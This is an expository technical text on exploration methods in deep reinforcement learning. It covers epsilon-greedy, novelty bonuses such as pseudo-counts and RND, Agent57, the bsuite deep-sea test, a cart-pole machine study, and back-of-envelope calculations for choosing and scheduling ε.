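Held actions, easier tasks and pretrained policies help in problems where plain epsilon-greedy would leave an agent stuck. Much of the evidence on how often agents get stuck in practice comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of 60 Atari 2600 video games. The agent sees the screen, chooses among up to 18 joystick actions, and receives changes in the score as its reward. The games run at 60 frames per second, so the usual training budget of 200 million frames is about 39 days of play.

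### Montezuma's Revenge

DQN, which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2015, was the first agent to match people on a large number of Atari games. On Montezuma's Revenge, DQN with epsilon-greedy scored 0 after 200 million frames. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to earn the first reward the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, avoid an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key.

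Researchers responded with exploration bonuses for deep networks. The agent trains on the game's reward plus β times a measure of how unfamiliar the current screen is. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) derives this measure from a model that assigns a probability to every screen. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. The pseudo-count is

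N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

and the bonus is 1/√N. Suppose the model simply records frequencies, and one of the last 100 screens was this one. Then ρ is 1/100, ρ′ is 2/101, and N is exactly 1. A model that treats similar screens alike also gives a new screen a positive count if it resembles old ones, so the method works even when no screen ever repeats.

The bonus brought quick progress on the games Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. But the agent also mixed the actual returns of whole episodes into its Q-learning targets, which improved the results even without a bonus, so part of the gain over DQN did not come from exploration.

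Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, trace how the best scores on the game then rose:

| Method | Score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| DQN with epsilon-greedy (2015) | 0 |
| Pseudo-count bonus (2016) | 6,600 |
| Human demonstrations (2018), random network distillation (2019) | about 14,000, the end of the first level |
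| Go-Explore (2019) | 400,000 |

Random network distillation (RND) computes a bonus without a probability model. The agent trains one network to match the output of another, whose random weights stay fixed. The bonus is the size of the error, which is larger on unfamiliar screens.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of places the agent has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there with random actions. In the original version, it returned by restoring a saved state of the game instead of repeating the journey. Random actions therefore have to find only the last stretch of each new route, as in the hallway where the policy for one goal explores for the next. A second phase then trained a policy on the best routes. Its score of 400,000 is not directly comparable with the others, because Go-Explore used saved states and knowledge about the game.

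### Agent57

An agent that does well on one famous game may do badly on others. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot et al., 2020) presented the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual test set. The agent trains 32 policies together, each with its own weight β on the novelty bonus and its own discount factor. The bonus combines novelty within the episode with novelty over all of training. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm picks a policy based on the game scores the policies have recently earned. If the bonus does not help in a game, the bandit soon picks policies with β = 0 more often.

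Scores in the table are scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is the human benchmark. The last column is the score that an agent exceeds on 95% of the games.

| Agent | Novelty bonus | Games above human | Median score | Score exceeded on 95% of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | no | 52 | 1,936% | 50% |
| R2D2 with a bandit that sets the discount factor | no | 54 | 2,358% | 93% |
| MuZero | no | 51 | 2,382% | 0.03% |
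| Never Give Up | yes | 51 | 1,360% | 64% |
| Agent57 | yes | 57 | 1,933% | 117% |

The bonus matters only on a few games. R2D2 with the bandit but no bonus beat the human score on 54 games, and its median score was higher than Agent57's. Never Give Up, Agent57's predecessor, always gave its exploratory policies the same share of the episodes, and it beat the human score on fewer games than R2D2 did.

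A small experiment shows how a novelty bonus can do harm. An agent moves around an empty room of 15 × 15 cells, and the episode ends when it picks up a coin worth 1. An agent rewarded for novelty avoids the coin, because it can explore no further after picking it up. As the weight on the bonus rose, Never Give Up's single network struggled to learn the shortest path to the coin. Using separate networks for the game's reward and the bonus made the agent far more robust. The same conflict explains why Never Give Up played the game Surround no better than a random player, while R2D2 reached the best possible score.

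Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, or about 2.6 years of play. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion, or about 41 years. Skiing is hard mainly because the player receives the penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run, so the agent has to work out which earlier moves caused it. R2D2 without any exploration bonus also beats people at Skiing when its discount factor is 0.9999. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) later reduced the experience needed by a factor of 200. On Asterix, its agent scored about 862,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had about 2,800 after a billion.

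### Bonuses on the other Atari games

Agent57 differs from older agents in many ways, so its results do not isolate the effect of the exploration bonus. Taïga and colleagues trained one agent, Rainbow, for 200 million frames per game and changed only the exploration method. On Montezuma's Revenge, the newer RND bonus did no better than two versions of the older pseudo-count bonus. All three reached about 5,000 points, and epsilon-greedy did much worse.

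Epsilon-greedy and the bonuses showed no visible difference overall on the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore. The table gives intermediate scores, after 50 million frames, for four hard games and two easy ones. ICM gives the agent a bonus for reaching screens it fails to predict, and NoisyNets adds learned noise to the network's weights instead of using a bonus.

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | Pseudo-count | RND | ICM | NoisyNets |
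|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge (hard) | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 1,161 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar (hard) | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 951 | 904 |
| Venture (hard) | 1,460 | 1,118 | 1,435 | 1,443 | 1,220 |
| Private Eye (hard) | 128 | 949 | 320 | 12,156 | 96 |
| Robotank (easy) | 62 | 5 | 62 | 61 | 64 |
| Asterix (easy) | 5,722 | 4,959 | 6,489 | 5,932 | 13,982 |

With only five runs per method, one or two lucky runs could explain a score like ICM's on Private Eye. Across all 60 games, each bonus raised the score on a few and lowered it by a similar amount on others. Only NoisyNets clearly beat epsilon-greedy overall.

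The bonus settings were tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, which might have led to too much exploration in other games. Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned two of the bonuses on five easier games, and the overall result stayed the same. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

One explanation is that the list of hard games was out of date. Researchers chose those games because DQN with epsilon-greedy failed on them, but Rainbow does not. Rainbow replays surprising transitions more often than others, so it can learn from a reward that random actions found only once or twice. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, suggests that better learning from delayed rewards explains much of the progress on these games.

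The earlier version acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which added only the RND bonus to Rainbow and left out other techniques from the original RND work that were critical to its final score. The result therefore concerns bonuses added to an existing agent without other changes. Agent57's success on all 57 games is compatible with this result, since Agent57 can reduce the bonus in games where it does not help.

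No single kind of exploration bonus suits every hard problem. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) compares RND, which measures novelty over all of training, with a bonus that measures novelty only within the current episode. RND did well on Montezuma's Revenge, where the rooms are the same in every episode, and poorly in Habitat, a simulator of home interiors. The episodic bonus did the opposite. The product of the two bonuses nearly matched RND on Montezuma's Revenge and beat it in Habitat, where the episodic bonus alone did better still.

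### Tests built to require deep exploration

Atari games mix exploration with vision, memory and delayed rewards. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), known as bsuite, offers small tests that each target one ability, and the deep sea is its test of deep exploration. The agent gets 10,000 episodes on grids of size N = 10, 12 and so on up to 50. Of the three deep learning agents DQN, A2C (a policy-gradient method) and Bootstrapped DQN, only Bootstrapped DQN handled the large grids. It trains several value networks and follows one of them for a whole episode.

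We can calculate from chance alone where agents that explore with noise should start to fail. In 10,000 episodes, an agent that flips a coin at every step opens the chest about ten times on average when N = 10. Its chance of opening the chest at least once is 46% when N = 14 and 1% when N = 20. In *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023), DQN failed on a grid of size 30, while a version of Q-learning that tracks uncertainty solved it. Only 62 of the 468 task variations in bsuite measure exploration, so a good average over the whole suite can hide a complete failure to explore.

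Deep exploration methods also differ in how much of an environment they cover. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* removes all rewards from the deep sea and counts the cells each agent visits. Its own method, a bonus for untried actions, covered the whole grid at every size tested. Bootstrapped DQN did so at sizes 30 and 35 but not at larger sizes. After the early part of training, RND found new cells only slowly.

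RND gives the agent a bonus only when it arrives in a new state. Nothing makes an action look valuable before the agent has tried it, so the agent may never take the step that would earn the bonus. On Montezuma's Revenge, random actions and the network's shared weights evidently led the agent to enough new states. The deep sea test treated every cell as unrelated to the others, so experience in one cell could not raise the estimated value of another.

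### Agents that find good behaviour and do not learn it

An agent can score low because it explores poorly or because it fails to learn from good experience. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compares the average return of an agent's policy with that of the best 5% of the episodes it has experienced. A small difference suggests that the agent has learned what it can from its data and needs better data. If the difference is large, the agent has found good behaviour but can't reproduce it.

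Across five representative Atari games, DQN and PPO closed only about a third of the gap between their starting performance and their best experience. On Montezuma's Revenge, DQN's average stayed near zero although its best episodes were clearly better. Adding the RND bonus to PPO improved its returns but also widened the gap between its performance and its best experience, as did using a larger network for DQN. On HalfCheetah, an easy simulated running task, there was almost no gap.

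The measure overstates the problem when returns depend on luck. Suppose an agent already plays as well as possible and its returns vary normally around 100 with a standard deviation of 50. Its best 5% of episodes average about 203, so the policy appears to earn only half of what it could. Berseth partly addresses this by testing simplified Atari games that are fully deterministic, where the agent could repeat its best episode exactly, and still finds a gap between the policy and its best 5% of episodes. But on one of these games, Breakout, much of the gap came from epsilon-greedy noise during play, and the policy came close to its best 5% when Berseth turned the noise off.

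Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, train an agent on a physical machine using a form of fitted Q-iteration with a neural network. A motor moves a cart along a rail, and the agent must swing up a pole that hangs from the cart and then balance it. In the standard set-up, the agent's cost falls as the pole rises, and the agent learned to balance the pole within 120 episodes of 400 steps in all five training runs.

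Several failures on this machine looked like poor exploration and had other causes:

- With a network of two layers of 20 units, the agent spent about 200 episodes spinning the pole in circles. A larger network usually got past this stage much sooner.
- All five standard runs became worse after about 200 episodes, although the agent had plenty of good data by then.
- When the agent saw only the current state, it could not balance the pole. The machine reacts with a delay of about 0.1 seconds, and the agent needed its recent actions and states as well.

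With the shaped cost, the agent learned at about the same speed in one run with ε = 0.1 and one with ε = 0. It eventually balanced the pole more steadily with ε = 0, with an average deviation of 0.8 degrees, compared with 1.5 degrees with ε = 0.1. One run of each is too few to show that ε = 0 is better, but it shows that the agent could learn without random actions.

The result changed when Lange and colleagues gave a lower cost only near the upright position. Four of five runs first found this position after roughly 45, 70, 145 and 210 episodes, and the fifth never found it in 300. When they added one recorded episode of a successful swing-up to the initial data, both runs learned about as fast as with the shaped cost, so exploration was the bottleneck.

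### Estimating how many random actions a problem needs

The theory of the myopic exploration gap suggests a rough calculation a designer can do before training. It depends mainly on k, the number of specific non-greedy actions the agent must take in a row before its return rises. This is often much smaller than the number of steps to the goal.

To estimate k, the designer writes down a route the agent should learn. For each point on the route, they estimate the return of a policy that follows the route up to that point and then reverts to its old behaviour. The longest stretch of the route without a rise in this return is the estimate of k. This estimate is 1 in the tree that rewards every correct turn and N in the deep sea.

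With four actions, the chance of a run of k specified actions depends on ε as follows:

| Specified actions in a row | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 400 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 64 million |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 26 billion |
| 6 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 4.1 billion | 1 in 4 × 10^15 |

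These are chances per try, where a try is one arrival at the point where the run must start. The column for ε = 1 is useful only for runs that start near the beginning of an episode, because an agent that always acts at random rarely reaches later points.

The next step is to compare these numbers with the budget. With a million episodes and one try in each, ε = 0.1 produces all three specified actions in about 16 episodes, but if four are needed, the probability of producing them at least once is about a third. A 95% chance of at least one success requires a budget of about three times the average wait, and a neural network may need several successes before it learns from them.

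Some details change the count greatly. If two of the four actions are suitable at each step, the chance of six suitable actions in a row rises from 1 in 4.1 billion to 1 in 64 million. If the agent can start the run at any of 100 points in an episode, it gets 100 tries per episode. If the suitable actions are all the same, the designer can make each random action last several steps, so one random choice may produce the whole run.

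### Misleading rewards and help from the environment

The calculation assumes that the agent gets stuck on the intended route. The designer should also look for other places where it could get stuck. Typical causes are a small reward near the start, an energy penalty that makes standing still the best simple policy, and a trail of rewards that ends away from the goal. In each case, k is the number of actions that separate the agent from the nearest policy with a higher return.

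Random actions may be less necessary when the environment itself takes the agent to many different states, as the pole-balancing machine did by starting each episode wherever the last one had ended. A designer who controls the starting state can do this deliberately. If k = 6, ε = 0.1 and one episode in ten starts halfway along the run, random actions complete the second half about once in 640,000 episodes, compared with once in 4.1 billion for the full run. After the agent has learned the second half, it needs only three random actions to reach the halfway point from the start.

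A pretrained policy reduces k in the same way if it already makes most of the right choices. Long episodes help in environments where an agent can undo a wrong step, because a random walk then has time to reach the goal.

### Cheap tests

Some tests take little compute compared with a full training run. The simplest is to let an agent act at random for several thousand episodes and record the returns. If none of n episodes succeeds, the success rate of random play is probably below 3/n. After ten thousand failures, for example, it is probably below about 1 in 3,300.

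A designer can also use random play to check whether the first steps are easy to learn. The designer tries each action at the start, continues at random, and compares the average returns. Laidlaw and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when the action with the highest average return under random play is also the best under optimal play.

Several training runs with different random seeds are more informative than one long run. In the sparse version of the pole task, the five runs searched for about 770 episodes in total and four of them succeeded, so a first success takes about 190 episodes on average. At that rate, about 21% of 300-episode runs would fail, which is consistent with the one failure in five.

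Training on smaller versions of the task shows how the difficulty grows. If each extra step in the route doubles the time to the first success, the agent is succeeding by chance, and more training will help only a little.

| What the runs show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Returns stay flat for every seed, and the best episodes are no better | The agent never meets a higher reward | A demonstration, closer starting points or easier tasks |
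| Some seeds learn well and others stay flat | The first success is a matter of luck | More random actions early on, a larger budget |
| All seeds settle at the same modest return | A misleading reward | A different reward, or deep exploration |
| The best episodes are far better than the average, even with noise off | The agent does not learn from its data | A different network, learning rate or set of inputs |
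| Returns are low in training but high with noise off | ε is too large | A lower ε late in training |

Two further tests distinguish exploration problems from learning problems. If the agent learns after the designer adds one successful episode to its data, as on the pole machine, exploration was the problem. The designer can also train a new network on the recorded data without collecting more. Lange and colleagues did this with 134 episodes from one run, and three new networks all learned policies about as good as the original. If they had failed, either the data or the training method would have been at fault, and a demonstration could have helped to tell which.

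### Setting and lowering ε

A constant ε is rarely the best choice. Early in training the greedy policy is nearly arbitrary, so random actions cost little. Later they do more damage. Usual schedules differ widely:

| Agent | ε at the start | ε at the end | Length of the decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow in the tests by Taïga and colleagues | 1 | 0.01 | 1 million of 200 million frames |
| NFQ2.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | a quarter of the training episodes |

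Rainbow spends 99.5% of its training with ε = 0.01. This is adequate when one random action can find an improvement. When the agent needs three random actions, each try is a thousand times less likely to succeed than with ε = 0.1. A schedule that lowers ε only after returns have begun to rise avoids this problem.

When only the final policy matters, the ε most likely to produce the right run rises with k and falls as the episode length H increases. A useful guide is εH, the average number of random choices per episode. With 400 steps and ε = 0.05, the agent makes about 20 random choices. On the pole machine, these regularly knocked the pole down even under policies that balanced it for minutes when acting greedily, so Lange and colleagues could tell good policies from bad ones only by testing them without the noise.

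If k is unknown, using several values of ε at once is safer than using one. Agent57 runs many copies of the agent in parallel to collect data, each with its own ε. Copies with a low ε follow the current policy far into the game, while copies with a high ε try unusual sequences of actions.

Sometimes the best ε is zero. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) ran Q-learning on deterministic grids where every step has a cost. Untried actions then look better than tried ones, as with optimistic initialization, so even a greedy agent explores. In one of their problems, Q-learning found the best route from the start in 0.17 seconds with ε = 0 and in 0.49 seconds with ε = 0.9.

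In that problem, none of the 100 runs learned the values of all states with ε up to 0.5, including purely greedy action, while all of them did with ε = 0.9. A designer who needs a policy that works from any starting state therefore needs a higher ε than one who needs a single route. Greedy action was also slower to find a distant goal in an open grid, where a random walk meets no obstacles.

In one-step problems, a designer can compute the exploration schedule. Che and McInerney (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, consider a service that recommends new films and updates its model once a day. They start from a prior belief about how much users will like each film, write the expected regret as a function of each day's exploration rate, and minimise it by gradient descent. After each day, they solve the problem again with the new data.

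The best schedule depends strongly on how many users arrive each day. Exploration on the last day of a campaign has no value for that campaign because no later recommendation can use the results. In these short problems, epsilon-greedy with a good schedule could beat a batched form of Thompson sampling, which draws random estimates according to the agent's uncertainty. The calculation assumes that rewards are linear in known features of the user, and it ignores what the service learns from its greedy recommendations.

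### When a bonus or randomized values are worth the cost

Deep exploration takes extra computation, for example to run additional networks, and adds settings to tune. In the Atari comparisons, it also lowered scores in some games where random actions were enough. It is worth trying when k is too large for the budget and the designer can't shorten the run with a better reward, closer starting points or a demonstration.

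Deep exploration adds little overhead in a small finite problem, because visit counts or optimistic starting values need only a table. With neural networks, the choice of method depends on the problem. A bonus for novelty over all of training suits an environment that stays the same, while a bonus for novelty within the episode suits one that changes each episode. Randomized value functions, such as those of Bootstrapped DQN, do not reward novelty itself, but they require several networks or output layers.

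A fair test compares the new method with epsilon-greedy on the same agent, with the same number of frames and on more than one task. If the method uses an exploration bonus, the designer should also include a way to reduce it, as Agent57 does, because a bonus that stays large can make the agent avoid finishing its task.

Adding noise does not replace deep exploration. *POPE* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems that a language model with 4 billion parameters almost never solved. It tried several methods that make the model's choice of tokens more random, including a reward for randomness. Each made only a few more problems solvable, and the model's output became so random that training suffered. *POPE* instead gives the model extra information about the solution during training.

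*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* encourages exploration by changing the objective instead of adding a bonus. It scores a policy by the best reward over several attempts, taking into account the agent's uncertainty about the rewards. An agent with one attempt should choose the action that looks best now, but with several attempts it scores higher by trying different actions.

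### Two worked cases

The pole machine has three actions, episodes of 400 steps and a budget of about 500 episodes. With the shaped cost, the return improves whenever the pole swings a little higher, so k is probably one or two. With ε = 0.1, a given pair of consecutive random actions occurs about once in 900 steps, or about 53 times in the first 120 episodes. The only obvious misleading reward comes from spinning, which the agent stops doing when its network is large enough. Epsilon-greedy is therefore enough, and ε can fall to zero once the agent balances the pole.

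With the sparse cost, the agent gets no useful signal until the pole is nearly upright, which takes even good policies 60 to 70 steps. Many different movements swing the pole up, so the measured average of 190 episodes to find the goal is a better guide to difficulty than a count of specified actions, which would suggest an impossible problem. At that rate, about 7% of runs would still fail to find the goal in 500 episodes. A single demonstration or the shaped cost removes this risk, and either is far simpler than a novelty bonus. Lange and colleagues found that the shaped cost did not measurably slow the swing-up.

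Montezuma's Revenge has 18 actions, and agents usually choose one every four frames, so 200 million frames give 50 million choices. With ε = 0.1, a particular sequence of three random actions occurs about nine times in training, and a sequence of four probably never occurs. Three actions last a fifth of a second, while the first key is many seconds away. Many slightly different movements lead to the key, so this count underestimates the chance of reaching it. The key is worth 100 points, and Rainbow with epsilon-greedy averaged 0.5 points after 10 million frames, so it was getting the key in at most about one episode in 200.

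Exploration is hard in this game because traps send the player back and each new room requires another long run without a reward. If the designer can restore saved states, starting episodes in later rooms shortens the run. If not, a bonus for novelty over the whole of training is worth using, since the rooms never change. After 50 million frames, RND had about five times the score of epsilon-greedy. The designer should then compare the agent's average score with the scores of its best episodes, because Berseth found that on this game RND also increased the amount of good experience that the agent failed to learn from.
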